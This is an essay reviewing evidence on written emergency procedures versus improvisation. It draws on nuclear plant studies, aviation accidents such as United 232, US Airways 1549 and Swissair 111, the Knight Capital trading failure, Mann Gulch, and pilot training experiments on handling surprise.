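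A leak at the top of the cooling circuit, like the one at Three Mile Island, shows the danger. In this type of reactor, pumps push water past the hot fuel under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, maintains that pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how full the whole circuit was. If a relief valve on top of the tank sticks open, steam escapes, the pressure drops, and water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil. The steam this produces pushes water up into the tank, so the level reading rises while the reactor is losing water.

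With event-based procedures, the operators have to recognise that there is a leak before they can choose the procedure for it. They see the high level on the gauge and conclude that the circuit is too full, so they have no reason to open that procedure. The emergency pumps have started automatically, and the operators cut them back to avoid overfilling the circuit. Every action makes sense given the diagnosis, but the fuel loses its cooling water and overheats.

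A symptom-based procedure starts from the instrument readings. After the reactor shuts down, the operators go through a fixed set of checks, whatever they think has happened. One check compares the water's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure. If the water is too close to boiling, the pumps have to keep running, however high the level in the tank. The operators can therefore keep the fuel cool even if they wrongly believe the circuit is too full, but they still need correct temperature and pressure readings.

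Written procedures can help even in an unforeseen reactor accident because a reactor stays safe as long as a few conditions hold: the fuel must stay cool, the chain reaction must stay stopped, and the radioactive material must stay inside. Engineers can write a procedure for each condition without listing the enormous number of accidents that could disrupt it. The response may be slower or clumsier than one designed for the actual fault, and it relies on the engineers having chosen the right conditions and instruments.

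According to *Task HF4*, a record kept by the American nuclear regulator (NRC), a December 1982 requirement made every plant submit plans for upgraded emergency procedures, and the regulator began auditing the results in 1984. The upgraded procedures still required some diagnosis, because they had separate branches for different accidents and operators used instrument readings to determine which branch to follow.

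### What crews still had to work out

Some people in the industry thought that operators now needed only to read the steps and carry them out. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis tested this at two plants in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). Up to 11 crews at each plant went through two difficult emergencies on a training simulator, giving 38 cases to analyse. The crews included all the operators then on shift.

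In one emergency, water leaked from the high-pressure reactor circuit into a neighbouring low-pressure system. A relief valve in that system sent the water to a tank inside the sealed reactor building. The tank burst, and radiation alarms went off in the building. This looked like an ordinary leak into the reactor building, and the researchers had timed the events so that the procedures led crews to the page for one. The neighbouring system then broke too, and at one plant reactor water spilled into another building.

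The page at that plant had an instruction to "try and identify and isolate the leakage" but no explanation of how to do it. The other plant had a procedure for this type of leak, but crews could not always get to it by following the steps. Most crews still worked out where the water was going, using system diagrams and alarm printouts. They also had to keep following the written steps, because these led to cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. Doing both at once was one of the hardest parts of the exercise. In an earlier, smaller study, crews had done most of their diagnosis during lulls in the procedure, which suggests that following the steps leaves less attention for thinking.

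In the second emergency, the reactor lost the water supply that carries away its heat, and a relief valve leaked even though its indicator read closed. The procedures did not help the crews find this leak. Cooling the reactor also lowers its pressure, so the crews had to notice that the pressure was falling more than their own actions could explain, and most of them did.

At one plant, the crews restored the water supply, and the procedures then sent them back to an earlier page. Some steps on that page would have undone the repair, but most crews realised this and skipped them. The background document for the procedures had warned that operators would need to use their judgement here.

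Crews did less well when the procedure left a decision to them. A note allowed them to start a safety system early if conditions "degraded". Starting it early would have helped with the leak but might have delayed the return of the water supply. Most crews did not realise that the decision was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. Most waited until a reading crossed a limit for which the procedure had a definite instruction. This may have been a side effect of training crews to follow detailed steps, or a sensible reluctance to take a risk without being told to.

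In each scenario at least one crew, or about 10%, struggled to find the source of the problem and deal with it. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced operators' need to improvise, but had not removed their need to understand the plant. The study supports the second claim better than the first, because no crew worked without procedures. It also does not measure how often procedures fall short in real emergencies, because the researchers picked situations in which the procedures would fall short.

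### Crises with a known right answer

To score a team, a researcher has to know what it should have done. Arriaga and colleagues could count missed steps because doctors already agreed on how to treat a severe allergic reaction. In the Australian trial, the handbook and the list of key tasks both reflected the same national guidelines, so groups with the handbook had something close to the list they were scored against. This is a fair way to test whether people do what experts recommend, but it doesn't help with a failure for which there are no recommendations yet.

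The nuclear study is more relevant because its crews had to fill gaps in their procedures. But its researchers also knew where the leak was and which valves mattered, so the study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has foreseen.

One crisis in the surgical trial came close to having an unknown cause. It began with unexplained low blood pressure and low oxygen, for which there were general checklists. Teams with checklists missed fewer steps in the group of crises that included this one, but the group also included crises that began with heavy bleeding, where the cause was plain. The result is therefore only weak evidence that checklists help when symptoms are unexplained. Siddiqui and colleagues recorded one checklist use in 49 emergencies, which suggests that people may also not pick up a general checklist unless someone has trained them to.

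A better experiment would include faults that none of the checklists cover, and would score the final condition of the patient or plant instead of the steps taken. Some teams would get specific checklists, some only general ones, and some none. If the teams with specific checklists did worst on the uncovered faults, then the checklists that help in familiar emergencies would be making the response to other faults worse, an effect the existing trials could not have detected.

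## What happens when no procedure fits?

A responder whose checklist does not cover the fault can make two opposite mistakes. She can keep following it when she should have adapted, and people will later call her inflexible, or she can depart from it and make things worse, and they will blame her for breaking the rules. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes this as a double bind. The responder may not know how serious the trouble is or whether her own idea would work, so she cannot tell which mistake she is about to make.

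### Two models of procedures

Dekker thinks organisations respond badly when no procedure fits because they misunderstand what a procedure is. They see it as the best thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job. They believe following it simply means applying "if this happens, do that", and that accidents happen when people don't follow it. They therefore respond to an accident with more rules and stricter enforcement. After American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, for example, headquarters in Europe sent out a set of new rules several inches thick.

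In the second model, a procedure is one resource among several. It cannot list every circumstance in which it applies, so people need skill to judge whether it applies now. Dekker's example is pilots' pre-landing checklist. Its items are mostly mechanical, such as lowering the wheels, and a computer could do them. Airlines still leave them to pilots because the timing and priorities differ from one approach to the next. On this view, an organisation should find out why its staff depart from procedures and train them to judge when to do so.

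Dekker has good evidence against the first model. Workers can disrupt an employer without striking by following every rule, and aircraft mechanics routinely improvise because they lack the right part or enough time. In the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire, the firefighters who died were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required. But Dekker overstates his case when he uses aircraft carriers to show that some very safe work happens "without procedures altogether", because the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied had many written rules.

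He also argues that stricter enforcement tightens the double bind, because people under pressure to comply wait for more evidence before they depart from a procedure. For example, suppose a responder loses *D* if she departs from a sound procedure, *F* if she follows an unsuitable one, and nothing if she chooses correctly. She should depart when the probability that the procedure is unsuitable is greater than *D*/(*D* + *F*). This threshold is 50% if *D* and *F* are equal. If her employer punishes departures so heavily that *D* is three times *F*, she will wait until she is 75% sure, and in a fast emergency she may run out of time first.

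Removing the punishment would not solve the problem, because people would then depart from procedures more often and some of those departures would fail. Dekker wants organisations to train people to judge better, but he admits that how to do this "remains elusive". His second model is also hard to test, because if good outcomes are the only sign of good judgement, the claim that good judgement produces safety is circular.

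### Three departures that limited the damage

The crew of United Airlines flight 232 had no procedure for the failure they faced. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of their DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, which use pressurised fluid to move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The pilots' controls stopped working. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all thought losing all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure, according to *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) by the NTSB, the American board that investigates transport accidents.

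The crew started with the checklist for shutting down an engine, and while going through it the flight engineer noticed the empty hydraulic gauges. By then the aircraft was rolling into a descending right turn. The captain reduced power on the left engine, and the wings came level. The crew could now steer only crudely, by varying the power of the two remaining engines. An off-duty training pilot among the passengers offered to help, and the captain put him in charge of the throttles, which he worked with one hand on each.

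Flying this way was very hard. The aircraft pitched up and down in a cycle of about a minute, and a change of power could take 20 to 40 seconds to have an effect. Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, at about 215 knots. The right wing struck the ground first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

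Afterwards, the investigators had other DC-10 pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. The pilots could control the speed, the direction or the touchdown point, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that training would not have helped, and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

On 15 January 2009, geese wrecked both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, about a minute and a half after it took off from LaGuardia airport in New York. The plane never climbed above about 3,060 feet, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) explains that it was three pages long and that Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000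 feet.

The captain called for this checklist 17 seconds after the birds hit. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that no pilot could have restarted. They got through about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water. They also never reached the step for starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, but the captain had already started it. This kept the power on, along with the computer protections that help prevent a stall. He ruled out two airports and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people survived.

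Simulations supported the captain's choice. Pilots could reach a runway only if they turned towards it immediately, and the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do failed. But the NTSB attributed the good outcome mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances", including good visibility, calm water, nearby boats, and an aircraft equipped for long flights over water. The captain flew more slowly than he intended, and the aircraft hit the water hard enough to break open the rear fuselage.

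The investigators asked for a better checklist, written for a low-altitude failure, although the case is often told as a success of judgement over written procedure. They also described adding "gates", instructions such as "if you are below 3,000 feet, go to step 27", so that crews do not get stuck in steps that no longer apply.

The staff of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan had days to respond. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake shut down its four reactors automatically, and the tsunami that followed flooded the buildings housing the seaside cooling pumps. Three reactors lost the systems that remove their leftover heat, but all four still had ways to pump water into the core, so the fuel was not in immediate danger. The plant also had outside electricity because one power line had stayed in service after the earthquake, according to TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima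 Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1*.

Masuda (2014), who was in charge of the site, describes the repair in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima*. His staff first walked through the flooded buildings in the dark, while tsunami alerts continued, to see which equipment still worked. In each damaged unit, they concentrated on one of the duplicate cooling systems. The company had replacement motors flown and trucked in. About 200 people then laid nine kilometres of temporary cable by hand within a day to connect the pumps to the surviving power supplies and to generator trucks. Masuda says a job of this size would usually take 20 people more than a month. By the morning of 15 March, all four reactors were in cold shutdown, meaning the water in them was below boiling point.

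Masuda is a manager describing his own success, so his account may leave out plans that went wrong. His company has since turned much of the improvisation into procedure. It keeps spare motors and cables ready, and once or twice a month its teams practise replacing motors, repairing pumps, connecting cables and clearing debris.

### Two repairs that made things worse

Troubleshooting backfired on Alaska Airlines flight 261. On 31 January 2000, the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail that keeps an aircraft balanced in pitch, jammed on an MD-83 flying from Mexico to San Francisco. The pilots could still control the aircraft with effort, and they flew on for about two hours. They used the stabiliser's electric motors to try to free it, and when it came loose, the aircraft dived thousands of feet. They recovered and kept working on the problem while preparing to land at Los Angeles.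 About ten minutes later the damaged mechanism gave way completely, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots could not have known what freeing the stabiliser would do, because they did not know that the screw mechanism holding it had almost worn through.

Software ruined Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In the preceding days, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's share orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still had a disused function on it. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so orders marked for the new code activated the old function on that server. That function no longer counted how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. The system made four million trades from 212 customer orders, and the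 firm eventually lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American financial regulator.

The technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then ran the old function too and began sending runaway orders, as the eighth was already doing.

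The staff rolled back the release, which is a generic mitigation and a sensible first move when a new release causes trouble. The rollback failed because the earlier version was safe only as long as nobody used the old switch, and customers' orders were still using it. Generic mitigations therefore rely on assumptions, in this case that the old version would still be safe under the new conditions.

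The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting its order system when it behaved abnormally, and that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have saved over $350 million. Knight usually appears in lists of failed improvisation, but it is also a good argument for runbooks, since a very short one might have prevented most of the loss.

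### Swissair 111 and the faster descent

Dekker's main example of a procedure causing harm is the crash of Swissair flight 111 off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998, with 229 people on board. According to the January 1999 newspaper article he relies on, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly after the crew noticed smoke, but the captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on going through the checklists. The fire spread, and the pilots lost control. Dekker uses the two pilots to illustrate his two models.

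*Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada finished four years after that article, gives a less tidy account. The pilots noticed an odd smell at 33,000 feet and agreed that it came from the air conditioning. Five minutes after the first smell, they decided to divert to Halifax, but they were too high to land directly. After ten minutes, they agreed to dump fuel to lighten the aircraft for landing, and then turned away from the airport to do so. The aircraft's systems began to fail in quick succession only after about 13 minutes, and it hit the sea less than 21 minutes after the first smell.

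The pilots of Swissair 111 did not know that a fire was spreading above the cockpit ceiling. *Swissair 111* (Steenblik, 2003) quotes the lead investigator as saying that nothing in their training would have alerted them to a possible fire there. They diagnosed air-conditioning smoke and turned to the checklist for it, which did not fit the fire. The NTSB's report on the Hudson landing notes the Swissair investigators' finding that the checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, so no crew could have relied on finishing it before the crash.

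*TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, a post on a pilots' forum, appears to reproduce the investigators' calculation for a theoretical emergency descent, faster than the one the crew flew. In that calculation, the autopilot would have disconnected about five nautical miles from the runway, and more systems would have failed during the approach. At the earliest, the aircraft could have crossed the start of the runway 36 seconds after the flight recorders actually stopped, and it would have needed about 35 seconds more to land and stop.

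According to BTW Media's paraphrase, the Swissair 111 investigators concluded that an approach to Halifax begun at any point after the first smell would have taken longer than the cockpit remained safely usable. CBS News' *No Chance In '98 Swissair Crash* reported this to mean that the pilots had no chance. Aviation Week's *TSB Closes the Book on Swissair 111* said more cautiously that they "might not have had a chance to land safely".

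Swissair 111 is poor evidence that following a procedure killed anyone. The aircraft stayed in the air for five minutes after the earliest time at which it could theoretically have reached the runway, so a successful landing cannot quite be ruled out. The conclusion that it could not have landed safely rests on a judgement about conditions in the cockpit. The crew would have had to commit to an emergency descent before they knew there was a fire, and then land while the aircraft's systems failed. Many people draw the lesson that crews who find smoke of unknown origin should land first and troubleshoot later. That may still be a good rule, because another fire might spread more slowly.

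### Why these cases cannot settle the question

People remember these six cases because of how they ended, so they provide very little evidence of how often improvisation works. The NTSB's report on United 232 mentions a Boeing 747 that lost all of its hydraulic systems over Japan in 1985. That crew also tried to steer with the engines, but the aircraft crashed and more than 500 people died. The two aircraft were damaged differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but someone who knew only about United 232 would think much better of the technique than someone who knew about both. Few people remember the flights on which one hydraulic system survived and the crew used it to land safely.

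Dekker makes the same criticism of studies that blame accidents on broken rules. One study for an aircraft manufacturer named departures from basic procedure as the primary factor in almost 100 accidents. That count means little unless we know how often crews depart from procedure without having an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews departed from procedure in 60 out of 100 emergencies that ended in an accident. If they also did so in 5,400 out of 9,000 emergencies that ended safely, the rate is 60% in both groups, and departures made no visible difference. If they did so in only 900 of the 9,000, emergencies with a departure were almost 13 times as likely to end in an accident. Even then, crews might depart from procedure more often when an emergency is already going badly.

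Hindsight also distorts how we judge individual cases. The first officer of flight 1549 tried to relight engines that were beyond saving, which looks like a waste of time to us, but he did not know their condition. If an engine had started, people would say that spending those 30 to 40 seconds on the checklist had saved the flight. We would probably also call Knight's rollback quick thinking if it had worked.

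The cases also lack a comparison, because nobody can rerun an emergency with the same crew doing something else. The nearest substitute is a simulator. The simulations of flight 1549 support the decision to land on the river, and those of United 232 show that other pilots could not have done much better. These findings are useful for judging particular decisions in particular aircraft, but they don't show whether an airline would lose fewer passengers overall if it gave its pilots more freedom.

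Comparisons between neighbouring plants can mislead. The same earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, where staff also improvised, for instance by pumping in seawater, but three reactors still melted down. Daini had kept an outside power line, while Daiichi had lost almost all of its electricity, so the better work at Daini explains at most part of the difference.

### Conditions that may separate the successes from the failures

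The cases are still useful as a source of hypotheses. The table sets out the position of the responders in each one.

| Case | What they knew | What they could undo | Time available | Was there a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United 232 | The controls were dead, but two engines worked | Changes of power, after a delay; not the landing | 44 minutes | Not in the air |
| US Airways 1549 | Both engines had lost thrust; not that restarting was impossible | Very little, since there was no height to spare | About 3.5 minutes | Not in the air |
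| Fukushima Daini | Which equipment had survived, after inspection | Most of the temporary wiring | Under four days | Yes, once they restored cooling |
| Alaska 261 | The stabiliser had jammed; not how worn its mechanism was | Not the release of the jam | About two hours, then ten minutes after the first dive | Not in the air, but they could still fly with the jam |
| Knight Capital | The system was building up huge positions; not why | The code change, but not the trades | 45 minutes | Yes, disconnecting from the market |
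| Swissair 111 | There was smoke; not that there was a fire above the ceiling | The turn away from the airport, at the cost of time | About 13 minutes before systems failed | Not in the air |

How people used their time seems to matter more than how much they had. Knight's staff had about as long as the crew of United 232, and far longer than the crew of US Airways 1549, but their response failed.

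One hypothesis is that improvisation works better for keeping a system in a tolerable condition than for repairing it while it is running. After their backup pump failed to help, the United crew never tried to repair the hydraulics and concentrated on flying with what they had. The Alaska pilots and Knight's staff tried to fix a fault in a system that was still operating. Staff at Daini also made repairs, but to cooling equipment for reactors that had already shut down and were getting water from other pumps. The hypothesis would be weakened if a larger set of incidents showed that repairs to running systems succeed just as often.

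Improvisation may also work better when each step is small and reversible. The United crew could change the power slightly, see what happened and change it back, and so learn how the damaged aircraft behaved. Freeing a jammed stabiliser is a single step that can't be undone. Even when a step can be undone, its effects may remain. Knight's staff could reinstall the code but not take back the trades that the servers had made in the meantime.

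A third possibility is that responders should put the system in a safe state, if it has one, before they experiment. This would have helped most at Knight, where the firm could have disconnected first and spent the rest of the day looking for the fault, though it would have had to turn away customers. The rule helps less in an aircraft, where the nearest thing to a safe state is being on the ground, and the crew has to weigh the danger of landing at once against the danger of staying up. The rule also requires someone who is allowed to stop the system and won't suffer for a false alarm.

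Finally, it may help if one person keeps operating the system while others work on the problem. On flight 1549, the captain flew while the first officer worked through the checklist. At Daini, the emergency centre sent staff with operating experience to the control rooms so the operators there could concentrate on the reactors. The Swissair pilots also divided their work, but that was not enough when nobody could see the fire.

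Anyone could invent other conditions that fit these cases equally well. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can cover at most six. A proper test would need hundreds of incidents, including minor ones. Researchers would have to rate the conditions in each incident before learning how it ended.

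## How do people improvise well, and can it be trained?

Someone who improvises has to notice that events no longer match her expectations, find an explanation that fits, try something, and watch the result. She usually has to repeat these steps.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, quote an airline pilot who did all of this aloud in a flight simulator. From take-off, his airspeed indicator fell a further knot below the true speed every second. He noticed that the indicated speed was hardly increasing, although the engines were at full power and the other readings looked normal. He guessed that the indicator might be wrong, but put off checking while he turned the aircraft. Then he tested the idea by slowing towards a stall, where the wings no longer produce enough lift. The indicator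 read 50 knots, too slow for this aircraft to fly, but the aircraft kept flying. He decided to ignore the indicator and fly by nose angle and engine power.

This was a good test in that a faulty indicator and a real loss of speed would have produced different results, but it was riskier than necessary. A pilot who stalls at about 1,000 feet has little height in which to recover, and this pilot could have learned much the same by comparing the indicated speed with the angle of the nose and the rate of climb.

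### Recognition and surprise

In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders how they had made difficult decisions. The commanders said they had rarely compared options. In Klein's explanation, the recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person recognises a situation as one of a familiar type. She then knows the usual action, which signs to watch and what should happen next. She imagines carrying out the action, and if she sees no serious problem, she does it without searching for a better one. Otherwise she adjusts it or considers the next one that comes to mind.

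People who know what should happen next can also notice when it doesn't. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire did not die down as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He could not say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

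The model is less helpful about what to do when recognition fails. Responders can also mistake one type of situation for another, as the Three Mile Island operators did when they thought a leaking cooling circuit was overfull. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it is trustworthy only where reliable cues exist and people have had a chance to learn them. An unexpected failure may offer few such cues, so experience probably helps responders more in noticing that something is wrong than in identifying the problem.

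In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) point out that people can be surprised by things they had already thought of. The event may be more frequent or larger than they expected, or they may have misunderstood what causes it. In each case, they have to rebuild their understanding of the situation before they can regain control.

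Stress makes it harder to improvise well. Psychologists distinguish startle, a rapid stress response to something sudden or threatening, from surprise, the realisation that events don't fit one's expectations. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), Chen, Landman and colleagues had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios while pressing a button to show whether the numbers they heard were odd or even. The more startled the pilots said they had been, the more slowly they responded to the numbers. Surprise was not significantly linked to their speed, but it might still impair tasks much harder than sorting numbers, such as working out why an aircraft is behaving oddly.

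People also tend to explain away evidence against their first idea. Paries and Somvang describe one remedy, the "crystal ball" technique. Someone tells the team that an infallible crystal ball has shown their explanation to be wrong, and the team has to find another that fits the same evidence. This takes time, so it suits a slow failure better than a fast one.

Even a good explanation is a guess until someone acts on it and sees the result, which is easy to misread. In the invented payment outage, the responder misread her failed test payment. She would have done better to decide beforehand what result would count against her explanation.

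### Mann Gulch and the crew that did not follow

A good new method may also fail because the rest of the team does not understand it. The best-known example comes from Karl Weick's paper on the Mann Gulch fire, *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993). Weick uses "sensemaking" to mean how people form a workable account of what is happening around them.

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote forests, landed near a fire in Montana, where a local fire guard joined them. They took the fire for a "ten o'clock fire", the firefighters' term for one they would have under control by ten the next morning. Weick argues that they believed this for too long, partly because nobody around them seemed worried. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped to eat, and one of the men took photographs.

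Then the fire crossed the gulch below them and came uphill through dry grass faster than they could run. Dodge lit the grass in front of him and called to the others to lie down with him in the burned patch, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. They ran past him. Dodge survived in the ashes and two men escaped over the ridge, but the other 13 died.

Weick's explanation is that the crew had stopped functioning as a team. They had not worked together as a unit before, and most of them hardly knew Dodge. Shortly before lighting his fire, he had told them to drop their tools, which left them without a task. His order to step into the fire made no sense to them, and they had no reason to trust him. Weick thinks a team can survive such a breakdown if its members tell one another honestly what they see and know one another's roles well enough to carry on.

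A simpler explanation is that Dodge had only moments to explain a method none of the men had seen, beside a roaring fire, and some may not have heard him. Nobody can tell whether a crew that knew him better would have obeyed. Weick also relied on Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire*, which reconstructed the events decades later. But under either explanation, the method needed the others' cooperation, and they would have been more likely to give it if they had known beforehand that burned ground can protect people from a grass fire.

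### What people bring to an improvised response

People improvise with what they already know and have. The disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf studied an example in New York. On 11 September 2001, the city's emergency operations centre, where its agencies coordinate disaster response, was in 7 World Trade Center. The staff evacuated that morning, and the building collapsed in the afternoon. The staff worked from temporary quarters and within days opened a replacement centre in a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson.

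The staff had no plan for rebuilding the centre during the kind of disaster it was meant to manage. Kendra and Wachtendorf argue that the city's emergency organisation survived the loss of the building. The staff knew from exercises and earlier emergencies which agencies had to be there, what information each one needed and whom to call for equipment. They could therefore improvise the place and the furniture while doing fairly familiar work.

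The city was also lucky that it had planned an emergency exercise at the terminal for 12 September. Some of that luck came from preparation, since a city that holds more exercises is more likely to have something useful ready. One case cannot show how much the preparation mattered, because there is no comparable case without it.

### How teams reorganise

In 1999, Mary Waller reported on a small study of what separates teams that cope from teams that do not. She observed ten airline crews in a simulator and recorded how they gathered information, changed priorities and reassigned tasks after an unusual event. Crews' performance was related more to how soon they made such changes than to how often. A crew that waits to share out the work may reach the busiest part of an emergency with one member overloaded and another idle.

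Alyssa Stachowski, Seth Kaplan and Waller (2009) coded what 14 nuclear control-room crews said and did during a simulated crisis, then used software to find recurring sequences, such as one operator asking for a reading, another giving it and the first confirming it. The better crews had fewer of these sequences, and theirs were shorter and simpler. The researchers took this as evidence that standardised ways of interacting have limits in a crisis.

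Neither study shows whether a crew's pattern of interaction affects its performance or results from it. A struggling crew may fall into a rigid pattern, repeating the same exchanges, because its problem has not gone away, and a crew that understood the fault early may have shorter patterns because it had less to discuss. Researchers could test this by training some crews to vary how they interact and comparing their performance with that of other crews. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the American aviation regulator, found little research on resilience in teams.

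### When experience gets in the way

Paries and Somvang say that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unexpected one may unsettle them. If they are right, the most experienced people may sometimes be the worst at improvising. Bergström, Dahlström and colleagues (2009), in *Rule- and Role-Retreat*, looked for this effect in a simulation of a badly maintained passenger ship in a North Atlantic storm. Groups of five to seven people played the officers, working from printed reports and written orders. They had no list of options and could take any action they thought of. Each group played once, had a debriefing and training in emergency management, and played again the next day.

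The researchers observed three groups of student pilots, three of maritime students and three of experienced seafarers. In the first session, most of the student groups lost the ship. The seafarers did relatively well. They quickly set up a steep hierarchy under the captain, and their usual procedures were mostly useful. One captain saw early that his crew could not control a fire and ordered an evacuation.

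After the training, the maritime students did best and saved both the ship and the passengers. They knew enough about ships to invent solutions, and they now thought ahead. During a large fire, they sent people to the decks above before it could spread there. The student pilots also improved a great deal. They divided up the work and checked that people had carried out their orders. They still lost the ship, but they saved most of the people on board.

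The seafarers barely improved. Everything still went through the captain, so problems had to wait for him. When a bomb threat arrived while one group was checking for a leak, they stopped checking until they had dealt with the threat, though they had enough people to do both. In the first session, a captain had ordered his crew to muster stations, the assembly points for an emergency, and found that the simulated ship had none. His group kept asking about them and complained to the organisers. One of the student groups noticed before any emergency that the stations were missing and planned a different evacuation.

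This is suggestive, but much weaker than the paper's opening summary, which ranks the experienced groups below both others. In the paper's own descriptions, the student pilots lost their ship in the second session, while the seafarers had relatively successful outcomes. With only three groups of each kind, a single unusual captain could change the result. The researchers also judged mainly how the groups worked, because the outcome depended partly on the people running the simulation. They were looking for an overreliance on procedures, and nobody unaware of this checked their judgements.

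The simulation may have been unfair to the seafarers as well. Real passenger ships have muster stations, so a captain who assumes they exist is almost always right. But the instructions had stressed that players should assume nothing, and in an unexpected failure some usual assumption is false. The experiment would be more convincing if the seafarers had also played a version that matched their experience, so that researchers could see how much worse they did in the one that didn't.

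Hancock and colleagues report that some pilots with few flying hours drew on past experience to handle an unexpected event, while some with many hours could not. Flying hours are therefore a poor measure of readiness for surprises, though this does not show that experience does harm.

### Training for surprise

Airlines have usually trained pilots for emergencies in a predictable way. In 2013, Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they had to practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change in the wind near the ground and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised responding to each emergency but had little practice in recognising one.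 The researchers did not report measuring how surprised the pilots were, so it is hard to say how much surprise it takes to worsen pilots' responses.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO tested a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Half knew what would fail and repeated the same failures in blocks. The others met the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with changing winds and timing, and learned what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each block. This second group took longer to identify some of the failures during practice.

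Every pilot then took a test that combined the failures in a new way. One engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder became nearly useless. When one engine pushes much harder than the other, the aircraft tends to turn and roll, and below about 80 knots the controls are too weak to stop it. A pilot who feels control slipping may add power, but this increases the imbalance. To land safely, the pilots had to come in fast or descend steeply with little power. They had practised handling uneven power in the air, but not landing with it.

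Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway. Only two of the ten with predictable training did so, and four of the others lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of control by adding power.

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice. If the training had made no difference, only about one in 180 random divisions of these pilots into groups would produce a gap at least this big. But the groups were small, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points. The researchers also moved a few pilots between the groups to balance their experience, so the assignment was not fully random.

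The same experiment also tested the pilots on a problem unrelated to uneven power, the faulty airspeed indicator described earlier. Those with varied training took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise similar, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But the experiment provides no good evidence that varied training makes people better at handling surprises in general. The pilots with varied training seem to have learned how uneven power affects an aircraft, and could apply this when the details changed. This fits the maritime students' advantage over the student pilots, since both groups had the same emergency training but only the maritime students understood ships.

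### A procedure for being surprised

Another approach is to teach people a short routine for handling any surprise. The routine is a kind of runbook that organises the responder's thinking, whatever has broken. In the 2020 experiment, Landman and colleagues taught 12 airline pilots to take a deep breath to calm down, call out the basic instrument readings, state what they thought the problem was, and then make and carry out a plan. Another 12 pilots practised the same failures without the routine.

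All 24 pilots then flew four scenarios with unexpected failures. The pilots with the routine made better decisions, such as flying higher or leaving more room for the landing. They met 59.6% of the researchers' criteria for good decisions, compared with 34.4% for the others. They were no better at diagnosing the failures. In one scenario, heavy cargo broke loose and slid towards the tail, and none of the pilots worked out what had happened. Pilots could make good decisions without a correct diagnosis, so the routine may have helped them leave a margin while they were still unsure of the cause.

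The pilots with the routine were worse at controlling the aircraft immediately, meeting 54.6% of the criteria for quick control, compared with 77.5% for the others. After the cargo shift, at least five of them began calling out readings before they had brought the nose back down, although the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first. One took his deep breath and started reading his instruments while the aircraft was stalling. The pilots knew that the experiment was about the routine, which may have made them too eager to use it. Still, a general procedure can evidently distract people from urgent work just as a specific one can. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as the first step of the routine.

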